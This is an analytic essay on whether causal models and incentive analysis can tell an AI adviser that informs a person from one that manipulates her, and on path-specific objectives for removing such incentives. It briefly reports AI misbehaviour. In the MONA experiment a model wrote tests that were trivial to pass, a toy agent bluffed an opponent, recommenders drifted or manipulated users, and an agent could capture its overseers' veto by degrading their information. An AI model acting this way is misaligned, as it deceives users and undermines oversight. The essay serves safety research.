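# Whether causal models can separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation

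## Advisers, principals and causal diagrams

Persuasion, in its broad sense, is any attempt to change what a person believes or does. Doctors persuade patients to have operations, teachers persuade pupils that the continents move, and con artists persuade pensioners to buy worthless shares. All of them change what people believe, and often what they want, but the con artist manipulates his listener and the teacher ordinarily does not. Philosophers have proposed definitions of manipulation since at least the 1970s, and they still disagree. Some AI researchers have taken up the narrower question of whether a designer could use a model of an artificial adviser to tell if it will inform people or manipulate them. The model would describe what the adviser is trying to achieve, what it can say, and how its words affect the person who hears them.

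The *adviser* here is the agent, human or AI, that chooses what to say or show. The *principal* is the person whose interests the adviser should serve and whose beliefs or values it can change.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

An adviser persuades rationally by offering reasons or evidence that the principal can assess. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives her scrutiny. Coercion restricts her options by force or threats. Manipulation leaves her options unchanged but interferes with how she decides among them. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening her capacity to reason, perhaps by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They treat deception, which is deliberately causing false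 beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) compares three forms of influence using a medical example from the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor can convince a patient that he needs a drug, or she can force him to take it. She can also let him see that she will be upset if he refuses, so that he agrees in order to stay on good terms with her, though he is still not convinced that the drug is his best option. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this last case as manipulation.

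Manipulation is hard to define because it can rely entirely on true statements and can leave its target better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even accurate information might manipulate through the choice of what to include. It cites evidence that patients more readily accept an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than the same operation described as having a 10% fatality rate. Because manipulation sometimes benefits its target, Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the process, which they think manipulation always involves, from harm in the outcome, which may or may not follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats distinguishing harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as an open problem.

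### A patient and two advisers

A small example with both features will serve as the test case for every formal proposal. A patient must choose between treatments A and B. Exactly one of them suits her, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Her utility is 1 if she takes the suitable treatment and 0 otherwise. The adviser's utility is the same as hers, so they have no conflict of interest. Without advice, she picks A because it is more likely to suit her, and her expected utility is 0.6.

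The adviser sees a test result that settles whether treatment A or B suits the principal. If A does, she will choose it anyway, so the adviser stays silent. If B does, the adviser has to change her mind. The informing adviser does this by showing her the test result, which nobody can fake. The frightening adviser withholds it and tells her horror stories about people who took A. The stories are all true, but the cases are unrepresentative and give her no good reason to think that A is wrong for her. She picks B because she is frightened.

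| Suitable treatment | Probability | Informing adviser | Frightening adviser | Her choice | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | Silence | Silence | A | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | Shows the test result | Tells true but unrepresentative stories about A | B | 1 |

Either adviser leads her to the right treatment every time and raises her expected utility from 0.6 to 1. Still, the frightening adviser looks like a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's opening list of things people ordinarily call manipulation includes playing on something the target fears about an option until she rejects that option. But this adviser told no lies, had no selfish motive and brought about the best available result, so the simplest grounds for calling it manipulative don't apply.

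For simplicity, the example assumes that the patient infers nothing from the adviser's silence, so her estimate stays at 0.6. A patient who knew the adviser's habits could work out from its silence that A suits her.

### Drawing the example as a diagram

Influence diagrams are drawings of decision problems and, according to Shenoy and co-authors, date from the mid-1970s. Analysts traditionally used them to help someone make a better decision. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine learning system will do once training has optimised it for some objective. Its version, the *causal influence diagram*, has three kinds of node: decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for all other variables.

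An arrow means that one variable causally influences another. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a lawn sprinkler in *Causality*. Turning on the sprinkler today changes how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow does nothing to the sprinkler today, so the arrow runs from sprinkler to grass. Arrows into a decision node also show what the agent knows when it chooses.

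The example needs six nodes:

true state → test result → message → belief → choice → utility

Another arrow runs directly from the true state to utility, because how good a choice is depends on which treatment really suits the patient. The message is the only decision node, because the adviser is the only agent in the diagram. The patient also makes a decision, but in the diagram her choice is an effect of her belief. No arrow runs from the test result to her belief, since she learns about the result only through the adviser's message, and none runs from the message to the true state, since the message cannot change which treatment suits her.

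Both advisers' diagrams have an arrow from message to belief, as would the diagram of practically any adviser worth listening to. A commenter on Ward, Everitt and colleagues' *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* remarked that any information a person receives changes the state of her brain.

A graph gives only the structure of a situation. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, separate it from a *model*, which also specifies how each variable depends on its causes. In a structural model every variable is a fixed function of its parents in the graph, and all the randomness sits in background factors outside the graph. For the patient the functions are short:

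- The true state is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, as the background factor decides.
- The test result equals the true state.
- Belief is her probability that A suits her. It is 0.6 after silence, 0 after she sees a result in favour of B, and somewhere below one half after the horror stories.
- Her choice is A if her belief is above one half, and B otherwise.
- Utility is 1 if her choice matches the true state and 0 if it does not.

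This list gives no function for the message. An agent supplies one by adopting a *policy*, a rule that determines its action from what it observes. The informing adviser and the frightening adviser therefore follow two policies for the same node of the same model. Both policies achieve the maximum expected utility of 1, so both are optimal.

### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

With these functions, one can ask what would happen if something were different. An *intervention*, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the function for a variable X with the fixed value x, then recomputes every variable that depends on X, directly or indirectly.

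The adviser's silence in the example shows how intervening differs from observing. When we only observe either adviser, patients who hear nothing always end up with the right treatment, because the adviser is silent only when A suits them. Their average utility is 1. If we instead force the adviser to stay silent whatever the test result, silence no longer carries any information about the patient's condition. The patient always picks A, and average utility falls to 0.6.

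A *counterfactual* applies an intervention to a case that has already happened. Suppose a patient heard the horror stories and took B, and we want to know whether she would have done well if the adviser had said nothing. First, we infer the background facts from what happened. The adviser spoke, so B suits her. Second, we set the message to silence and keep those facts fixed. Third, we run the functions forward and find that her belief is 0.6, she picks A, and her utility is 0.

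Incentive analysis needs one more device, the *nested counterfactual*, which lets a change take effect along only one causal route. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, illustrate it with a lecturer considering whether to put a lecture online. That would affect students' test scores directly, and also by changing how many of them attend. The nested counterfactual is what the scores would be if the lecture stayed in the lecture hall but attendance were whatever it would have been online. No actual class is like this, but the structural model still gives a definite value for the scores. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, suggest picturing two copies of the decision, one affecting the world only through the variable of interest and the other through every remaining route.

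For the patient, we ask what her utility would be if the adviser sent the same message but she had the belief that another message would have produced. Let M be the message, Q her belief and U her utility. Then $Q_m$ is the belief she would have after message m, and $U_{Q_m}$ is her utility if she had that belief while the adviser's actual message stayed the same. When B suits her and the adviser tells the stories, U is 1. If she instead had the belief she would have had after silence, she would pick A, so $U_{Q_{silence}}$ is 0.

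In this diagram the nested answer agrees with the ordinary counterfactual, because the message affects utility only through belief. The two can differ if the message also affects utility directly. Suppose any conversation lowers the patient's utility by 0.1 through time and worry, which adds an arrow from message to utility. She now gets 0.9 if she hears the stories and would get 0 with silence. If the conversation took place but her belief were as silence would have left it, she would still choose A and get −0.1. The message's effect through her belief is the difference between 0.9 and −0.1. All these figures are the same if the message is the test result instead of the stories.

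### Why designers want to test incentives

Incentive analysis is a way to work out what an agent stands to gain from changing some part of the world. Its central concept is the *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has on a variable when its decision affects its expected utility through that variable. A designer can look for such incentives before any agent exists. Carey and colleagues point out that the analysis predicts behaviour, if imperfectly, without details of the agent's inner workings, as long as the agent is smart enough to do what serves its goal. For example, a human pilot and an autopilot work differently inside, but both have reason to climb to a safe altitude. A designer can therefore use the analysis to assess a whole way of training systems, rather than only the one finished system that a test would cover.

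Everitt and colleagues apply this to an algorithm that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want posts that fit the user's interests, not polarising posts that change the user so that their clicks are easier to predict. If the designers could see from a diagram that a proposed objective rewards changing the user in this way, they could revise it before training. In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues list manipulation and deception among the concepts that build on causality, and think a causal understanding could also help regulators know what to look out for.

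The main alternative to a test on incentives is a list of forbidden tactics. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) measures persuasion by how far the listener's belief moves towards the speaker's preferred conclusion, and requires the speaker to keep an alignment score above a threshold. The score comes from a taxonomy of 11 misaligned strategies, including threats and impersonating an authority. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in long conversations, has judgement rules for 15 strategies. Such lists are concrete and evaluators can use them immediately, but they miss tactics their wording doesn't cover. The *CogManip* rule on fabrication concerns false data, references or facts, so it does not cover an adviser whose horror stories are all true. Someone would have to think of that tactic and write another rule, which a test on incentives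 would not require. An agent under pressure to persuade may also find tactics that nobody has thought of.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a causal diagram alone cannot show how strong one incentive is compared with another, that the designer must already know the causal relationships, and that diagrams work poorly when those relationships change over time. They think the causal knowledge is easier to get than it sounds, because many of the arrows follow from the designer's own choices about the agent and its objective.

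*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal influence diagram to analyse a training method meant to stop AI systems from earning reward by undesirable means. The usual remedy is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward, which works only if the overseer can detect the behaviour. The new method rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will prove later, and never for how later steps actually turn out. The diagram implies that an agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, and the new method did not. According to the same analysis, the agent still gains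 by making the overseer think well of its action.

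## Why informing and manipulating create the same incentive

An agent that gains when its overseer thinks well of it can win that good opinion through good work or flattery. Either way, it has an incentive to influence the overseer. Likewise, one of the patient's two advisers informs her and the other frightens her, but under the formal definition both have the same incentive to change her belief.

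### Computing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues break the instrumental control incentive into two questions: would it be useful for the agent to control a variable X, and is the agent able to? The nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$, the agent's utility if only X responded as though the decision had been d, answers both at once. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

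$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent has observed before deciding, which for the adviser is the test result. The right-hand side is the utility the agent can expect from behaving optimally after that observation. The left-hand side is the utility it can expect from the same behaviour with X reset. In an earlier version of the definition, Carey and colleagues state explicitly that it is enough for one alternative decision d to make a difference in one situation that can arise.

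For the patient, X is her belief, and d can be silence or the horror stories. For either adviser, resetting her belief gives the following:

| Suitable treatment | Utility with her actual belief | With the belief silence would produce | With the belief the stories would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When B suits the patient, utility falls from 1 to 0 if her belief reverts to what it would have been had the adviser stayed silent. The adviser therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her belief, and the table is the same whether it informs her or frightens her. As the last entry in the bottom row shows, if the informed patient had instead held the belief that the stories would have given her, she would still have picked B, and utility would still be 1. The adviser has an incentive even in the top row, where both advisers stay silent, because telling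 the stories would lead her to the wrong choice.

An adviser that wants only what the patient wants still has an incentive to influence her belief, because it shares her utility, which depends on her choice and so on her belief. An adviser that earns a commission of 1 whenever she takes B has this incentive too, and when B suits her, its figures are also 1 and 0. When A suits her, it tells her the stories anyway and she takes the wrong treatment. That is a good reason to distrust the commissioned adviser, but we learn it from the adviser's policy, since the well-meaning adviser also has an incentive to influence her. An adviser with no stake in her choice, perhaps because it earns a flat fee, would have no incentive to influence her belief, but its objective would also give it no reason to speak up when she was about to choose wrongly.

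The condition covers every optimal policy, so an incentive can disappear when the agent gains another way to succeed. Suppose the adviser could also order the treatment directly, whatever the patient believed. Ordering the right treatment would give a utility of 1, and resetting her belief would then change nothing, so the adviser would no longer have an instrumental control incentive on her belief. But frightening her would still give a utility of 1, so an optimal adviser could manipulate her without having the incentive.

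### Finding the incentive on a diagram

Designers seldom know all the functions and probabilities in the formula, but Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion that uses only the diagram's arrows. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

Half of the proof deals with diagrams that have no such path, because either no path leads from the decision to X or none leads from X to utility. In the first case, the agent cannot change X, so giving X the value it would have had under another decision changes nothing. In the second case, X may change, but utility does not depend on it. In both cases $U_{X_d}$ equals U, so no model with those arrows has the incentive.

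For the other half, they take any diagram that does have such a path and build a model with the incentive. The decision is either 0 or 1. Each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1. If X is instead given the value it would have had under the decision 0, the variables after X copy that 0 all the way to utility, which falls from 1 to 0.

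In the patient's diagram, the path from message to utility passes through her belief and her choice, so the diagram admits an incentive on both. It admits none on the true state or the test result, because no path leads from the message to them.

Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram *admits* an incentive, whereas a model *has* one. A missing path rules the incentive out, but when there is a path, the proof shows only that some model with these arrows has the incentive. The real situation may be a different model. For example, a patient who had stopped listening would keep her belief of 0.6 whatever the adviser said. Her diagram could still include the arrow from message to belief, since an arrow permits an influence without guaranteeing one. The diagram would then admit the incentive, but the adviser would not have it, because no message could change her choice.

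An agent with an incentive to manipulate may fail to act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) mention several possible reasons in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, such as too little training or a learning process that settles on an inferior strategy. They add that manipulation does not require an incentive. A system with random initial settings could manipulate someone by chance, though this is very unlikely. More realistically, a language model can learn manipulative behavior by imitating text from the internet, and examining its objective alone would not reveal this.

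The definition also excludes side effects. The horror stories might leave the patient afraid of hospitals for years. If that fear doesn't affect the adviser's utility, the adviser has no instrumental control incentive on it, even though the stories caused it.

### Wanting control and using it

An older concept, *value of control*, leaves out the question of what the agent is able to do. X has positive value of control if the agent could achieve more by setting X however it liked:

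$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}]$$

Here $g^X$ is a new function that the agent chooses for X along with its policy. Everitt and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and would therefore value control of the weather. Carey and colleagues object that this analysis overstates the incentives that shape agents' behaviour. For example, a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it.

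A variable X passes the diagram test for value of control if there is a directed path from X to utility after deleting arrows from observations that cannot help the agent. The path does not have to start at the decision, so the patient's true state passes because her utility depends on it, even though the adviser has no instrumental control incentive on it.

For her belief, by contrast, the diagram admits value of control, but the actual model has none. The adviser already achieves the maximum utility of 1 by talking to her, so it would gain nothing from being able to set her belief directly. It still has an instrumental control incentive, because its utility depends on the influence it already has. Neither concept distinguishes showing her the result from telling her the stories.

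### A recommender and a mathematics tutor

The algorithm that picks posts to earn clicks has a similar diagram. In the version that Everitt and colleagues draw, one path is:

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. An algorithm might act on this incentive by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so this could raise the click rate.

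A much more benign algorithm would have the same path. Suppose it shows someone a clear explanation of how vaccines work, and she finds the subject interesting and clicks on more articles about it. The explanation changed her opinions, which then led to more clicks.

Carroll and colleagues go further with an example in which the incentive is the whole point of the system. They consider a program that learns by trial and error in what order to set mathematics exercises, so that students learn more. Its path is:

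exercises → student's beliefs → learning outcome

This program is designed to have an incentive to change students' beliefs, and Carroll and colleagues say it would be effectively useless if it did not act on that incentive. If the student's beliefs always went back to what they were before the lesson, every order of exercises would lead to the same exam result, and the program would have no basis for choosing between them.

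Proposals to classify all intentional influence on people as manipulative would count tutoring as manipulation along with clickbait, though they would avoid the need to decide which influence is harmful. The same problem arises with systems that change what people want rather than what they believe.

### The relabelling argument

The recommender and the tutor have the same causal path, and only the node labels differ, so no test that works on a causal model can use the path to tell informing from manipulating.

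Suppose the adviser in one clinic can stay silent or show the test result, while the adviser in a second clinic can stay silent or tell the horror stories. As the example stands, the clinics still differ in two ways. The test result lowers the patient's probability that A suits her to 0, while the stories lower it only to somewhere below one half. Also, nobody can fake the test, so the first adviser cannot show a result in favour of B when A suits her, but the second can tell its stories whether or not A suits her.

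We can remove both details by supposing that the stories are so frightening that the patient becomes certain A is wrong for her, and that the clinic's computer releases them to the adviser only when the test favours B. Neither change makes the second adviser less manipulative. A criterion that relied on the first detail would be strange anyway, because the adviser could avoid being classed as manipulative by frightening her more.

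Now let m stand for the one message that each adviser can send instead of silence. The true state, the test result, her choice and her utility work as they did in the original example. The rules for the other two nodes are:

- The adviser can always stay silent, and can send m only when the result favours B.
- Belief is 0.6 after silence and 0 after m.

This model describes the first clinic if m means "show the result" and the second if m means "tell the stories". Everything else in the model is the same for both clinics. A formal test is a rule that takes a model and returns a verdict, so it must either pass both advisers or fail both. Interventions and counterfactuals do not help, because we calculate them from the same functions. Any new incentive concept defined on this model would have the same limitation.

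A test could avoid this problem by using the message labels, for example by failing every adviser that sends a message called "tell the stories". But then the verdict comes from whoever decided that messages with that name are manipulative, and the causal analysis adds nothing.

The argument shows that this six-node model cannot separate the two clinics, but another model might. Real patients in the two clinics would differ in ways the model leaves out, and the obvious response is to add some of those differences.

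### Adding more nodes

A causal model can include two paths from an adviser's message to a patient's belief, one through her fear and one through her understanding of the test result. An adviser who frightens her uses the first path and one who informs her uses the second, so a criterion that forbids influence through fear distinguishes them.

It does so only because the test's designer decided that fear is an illegitimate route, and that decision gives the wrong answer in other cases. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which give people no new information but do not clearly count as manipulation. The patient might also be afraid after reading an accurate medical test result. And an adviser can mislead her without frightening her, for example by picking whichever of two equivalent statistics makes A look worse.

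Another candidate is awareness, since the patient may not realise that the adviser is working on her fears. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert in some way, but they find it hard to say in general what the person must be unaware of. She might not know how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that a system is operating. Each would be a different node. A student could easily know none of these things while learning mathematics from an honest tutor.

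A node for evidence looks more promising, because the informing adviser seems to supply better evidence than the frightening one. The node would have to represent how strong the evidence is, since the frightening adviser's stories are true, and a true story about someone who took A is at least weak evidence about A. To write down the node's function, someone has to decide how strongly each message supports each conclusion and how far the patient's belief ought to move in response. That person would already have largely judged the adviser before running any test.

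Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, adds a node to solve a closely related problem, in which overseers can veto an AI agent's actions. The overseers might stop using the veto because they see the agent accurately and trust it, or because the agent has degraded their information, which Clark calls capture. Clark notes that the path criterion holds "for trust and capture alike", because in both cases the agent affects the outcome through what the overseers observe.

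Clark's solution is a diagram with a separate node for the agent's conduct. The agent can affect the overseers' observation through its conduct or through a direct arrow that bypasses it. Clark says that without the conduct node, the observation would have nothing to be truthful about. Trust is the case where the agent would do just as well if the observation were always truthful. In capture, the agent benefits from setting the observation independently of its conduct. Clark concedes that drawing the direct arrow assumes a channel for manipulation rather than deriving one from the agent's objective.

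This test would not identify the frightening adviser as manipulative. In the adviser's case, the patient's test result takes the place of conduct, and her belief takes the place of the overseers' observation. If her belief always matched the result, she would choose correctly every time and the adviser's utility would stay at 1. The adviser has nothing to gain from a false belief, so it passes. Clark's distinction suits agents that benefit from hiding something, but this adviser manipulates the patient into believing the truth.

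Even the original six nodes reflect modelling choices. The diagram could instead leave out belief and have an arrow straight from message to choice. The analysis would then show an incentive on her choice but none on her belief, because belief would have no node, even though the adviser had not changed.

Splitting a node can also cause problems. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it. Suppose a designer divides the patient's state of mind into "belief" and "confidence" and removes the incentive on belief alone. If the two rise and fall together, an adviser that still has an incentive on her confidence may tell her the same stories as before.

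Carroll and colleagues describe a deeper version of this difficulty. A person's beliefs, her preferences and the system that influences them are hard to separate cleanly, and an AI system may not represent the world in those terms at all. A researcher who inspected the system's planning might then not recognize a plan to change someone's mind. Carroll and colleagues see some hope in tools for examining the inside of AI systems, which have revealed, for example, activity in agents trained to play capture-the-flag that corresponded to the flag's status. But they also think that translating reliably between a system's concepts and ours might prove infeasible. A flag's status is also much easier to define than the difference between a patient's fear and her understanding.

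### What the incentive test is good for

The instrumental control incentive can be defended on the grounds that it was designed to find where influence is useful to an agent, and its definition doesn't imply that the influence is bad. In Carey and colleagues' online lecture example, the lecturer has such an incentive on attendance, which nobody would call manipulation. When Everitt and colleagues redesign the recommender to remove its incentive on opinions, they deliberately leave it an incentive on predicted clicks so that it will still deliver content people want. On this view, the designer decides which variables should be off limits, and the diagram shows whether a proposed objective creates an incentive to influence them.

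I think this defence works for the recommender, whose designers could declare users' opinions off limits and still offer a useful service. Carroll and colleagues have doubts about defining manipulation by incentives, but they expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. An easy check for such incentives before training is therefore worth having.

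Putting a variable off limits helps much less with the adviser and the tutor, because their job is to change that variable. If the designer puts the patient's belief off limits, the adviser loses its incentive to inform her as well as its incentive to frighten her, and otherwise it keeps both.

Knowing how strong the incentive is, which Everitt and colleagues admit a diagram cannot show, would not help either. Suppose the time and trouble of going through the test result lower utility by 0.1, while those of the stories lower it by only 0.02. When B suits the patient, informing her yields 0.9 and frightening her yields 0.98, so an optimal adviser frightens her. If the two reductions were swapped, an optimal adviser would inform her. In both cases, resetting her belief to what silence would have produced lowers utility by exactly 1, so the incentive on her belief is equally strong even though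 the adviser acts differently. To predict which message the adviser will send, the designer needs the actual numbers to compare the messages.

Both those numbers and the arrows may be hard to determine for a real audience. The designer knows what the adviser earns reward for because she chose it, but she cannot choose how a frightened person forms beliefs. People can also change over time. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender cannot addict a user in a single step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could try to shift her gradually. Similarly, after hearing ten alarming stories over a long series of conversations, the patient might stop reacting to the eleventh. A fixed function from message to belief will then mispredict her beliefs unless the diagram also records what she has heard before.

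## Removing the adviser's incentive to change beliefs or values

A designer who has decided which variables are off limits still needs a way to train an agent that has no incentive to influence them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designer rewards the agent only for effects on its goal that don't pass through the off-limits variables. The agent can still change those variables, but it gets no reward for doing so.

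### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call the marked part *delicate state*. A state is delicate if it is both *subtle*, meaning hard to write a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily cause harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and a recommender that tried to change them could do a lot of damage. "Manipulable" also applies to things outside people's minds, such as a share price.

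A state can be subtle for several reasons. It may be unethical to rank its possible values, as with political views, or the designers may doubt that they can rank them correctly. They may have a good reward but be unable to enforce it, because the agent could rewrite the program that computes it. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if an agent earned money by deliberately moving a market price. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

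By this definition, the patient's belief about which treatment suits her is not obviously subtle, because a true belief is better than a false one and a designer could reward accuracy. Her fears are harder to score, as is how she weighs a long life against a comfortable one.

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and influences pull them in many directions. But they admit that stability is hard to prove, because a state that has survived any number of harmless outcomes could still be shown unstable by one bad outcome from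 ordinary behaviour.

### The path-specific objective

Let Z be the delicate state, a the action under consideration, $\bar{a}$ a default action such as doing nothing, and π the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. Ordinary training maximises the expected return from a. The *path-specific objective* instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}\right]$$

which is the return the agent would get if it did a while the delicate state developed as it would have after $\bar{a}$. The formula uses the same kind of nested counterfactual as the test for an instrumental control incentive, but now as the training target. Since $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the same whatever the agent does, no path leads from its action through Z to its score, and the path criterion then rules out an incentive on Z.

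In the version of the patient's case where any conversation lowers her utility by 0.1, suppose her belief is treated as delicate and silence is the default. If B suits her and the adviser persuades her to take it, her actual utility is 0.9, but the path-specific score is −0.1 because it is calculated as if she still picked A. Silence would score 0, so the adviser stays silent.

An agent with the path-specific objective is not trying to keep the delicate state constant. An adviser rewarded for keeping the patient's belief at 0.6 would have a reason to stop her daughter from telling her about the test result. An adviser with the path-specific objective would not, because its score does not depend on what she actually comes to believe.

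To compute the score, the designer has to estimate how Z would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- A *policy baseline* simulates Z under some trusted policy. For the patient, this could be what she would believe after reading the clinic's standard leaflet.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how Z usually changes, for example that patients worry more as an operation gets closer.
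- A *fixed state* assumes that Z stays as it is now, so the patient's belief remains 0.6.

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as rules of thumb. With all three, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive returns.

Experiments on real people generally cannot measure path-specific effects that unfold over more than one step. Suppose a post keeps a user on a site for longer. The longer visit produces more clicks, which the designer is willing to count in the objective, but it also changes her preferences more, an effect the designer wants to exclude. To calculate the objective, the designer must know how much she would click during a long visit if her preferences had changed only as much as they would in a short one. No real user can make both visits at once, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

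The simplest use of the method predates the general theory. Everitt and colleagues proposed training a separate model of a user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. This is a fixed-state estimate in which Z is the user's preferences. If the recommender changes the user's preferences so that she clicks on every outrageous headline, its reward stays the same, because the frozen model still represents her earlier preferences.

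The frozen model has to predict what the original user would click on. If its training data came from people who had already scrolled through fifty angry posts, its predictions would reflect those posts, and the recommender could earn reward by showing material that appeals to an angry user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

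### An ice cream and a recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two small simulations. In one, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path always gets the agent there too late, for a reward of 1. A short path gives a reward of 10, but a person stands in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

The standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and scores 10. The path-specific agent computes its score as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path for a score of 1. Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents on the outcome the researchers wanted, subtracting 11 for pushing the person. On that measure, the standard agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent still scores 1, even though its training didn't include the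 penalty.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a version in which the path-specific agent took a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged the person into the river by accident. It then took the short path, because the person was already in the river. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what designers would want, since the agent adapts to changes without causing them on purpose. But an agent with no incentive to influence the person's position would gain nothing by pulling the person out. Likewise, an adviser with no incentive to influence a patient's fear has no reason to calm her down after frightening her by mistake.

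The other test used a simulated recommender from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each system scored 1 point per click. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Periodically, copies of the best-scoring systems replaced the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, and changed the score used to choose which systems to copy.

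Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

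The drift was built into the simulation, where users like whatever they see a little more each time, so the result is weak evidence of how fast real preferences change. But it shows that removing an incentive can leave much of the unwanted effect in place. Unlike in the ice cream example, Farquhar and colleagues could not score what they really wanted, because they did not know what a good change in users' preferences would be.

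### Incentivised side effects

In the recommender simulation, drift came from the recommender doing its permitted task well. Farquhar and colleagues describe a worse case, where the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise her. A recommender with a frozen model of her preferences would choose that content because she would click on it given her original preferences. The recommender would reliably radicalise her, even though it gained nothing from her new views. They call effects like this *incentivised side effects* and leave them to future work.

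The same thing could happen to the patient. Suppose an adviser earns reward for how long she pays attention, and horror stories hold her attention better than test results. Marking her belief as delicate doesn't stop the adviser from telling her the stories, because it still earns reward for holding her attention. The adviser has no instrumental control incentive on her belief, but the stories frighten her just as much.

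One alternative is to limit the change itself, whether it is deliberate or a side effect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in any single step. But a limit on changes to the patient's belief could favour the wrong adviser. Suppose the stories lower her probability that A suits her from 0.6 to 0.45, while the test result lowers it to 0. A maximum shift of 0.2 would allow the stories but forbid telling her the test result.

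### The method applied to the patient

The effect of the path-specific objective in the original example depends on which part of the patient's mind the designer marks as delicate. The table shows the expected score of three policies when silence is the default and there is no penalty for talking.

| Delicate state | Always silent | Informing adviser | Frightening adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
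| Her belief | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Her values | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Her fear, but not her evidence-based belief | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

If her belief is delicate, the score is calculated as if she always picks A, which is right 60% of the time. No message can improve that score, so the adviser has no reason to speak, but horror stories score as well as silence, so it has no reason to keep quiet either. If it stays silent, she is no better off than without an adviser.

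Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found a good and a bad result of this kind in two toy games. In the first, an agent that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise must defend or retreat while an opponent watches. The opponent wants to attack only a weak agent. Under ordinary training, the weak agent learned to defend in order to look strong. The path-specific objective removed the agent's influence on the opponent from its score, and the weak agent then retreated, as it would have preferred to do if nobody were watching.

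In the second game, the agent sees a number and sends a signal to a partner, who bets on the number. The agent usually does best if the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the partner. It can earn only by influencing the bet, so once the path-specific objective removed that influence, every signal scored the same and the agent learned nothing. The retreating agent's actions, by contrast, were useful to it apart from what the opponent learned by watching them. The patient's adviser is like the second agent, because its messages are useful only for their effect on her.

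Sahbane and colleagues compared this with *shielding*, which checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps it only if it passes. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. It requires a definition of deception and a safe starting policy. Their program also checked every possible situation, which may be impractical outside toy games.

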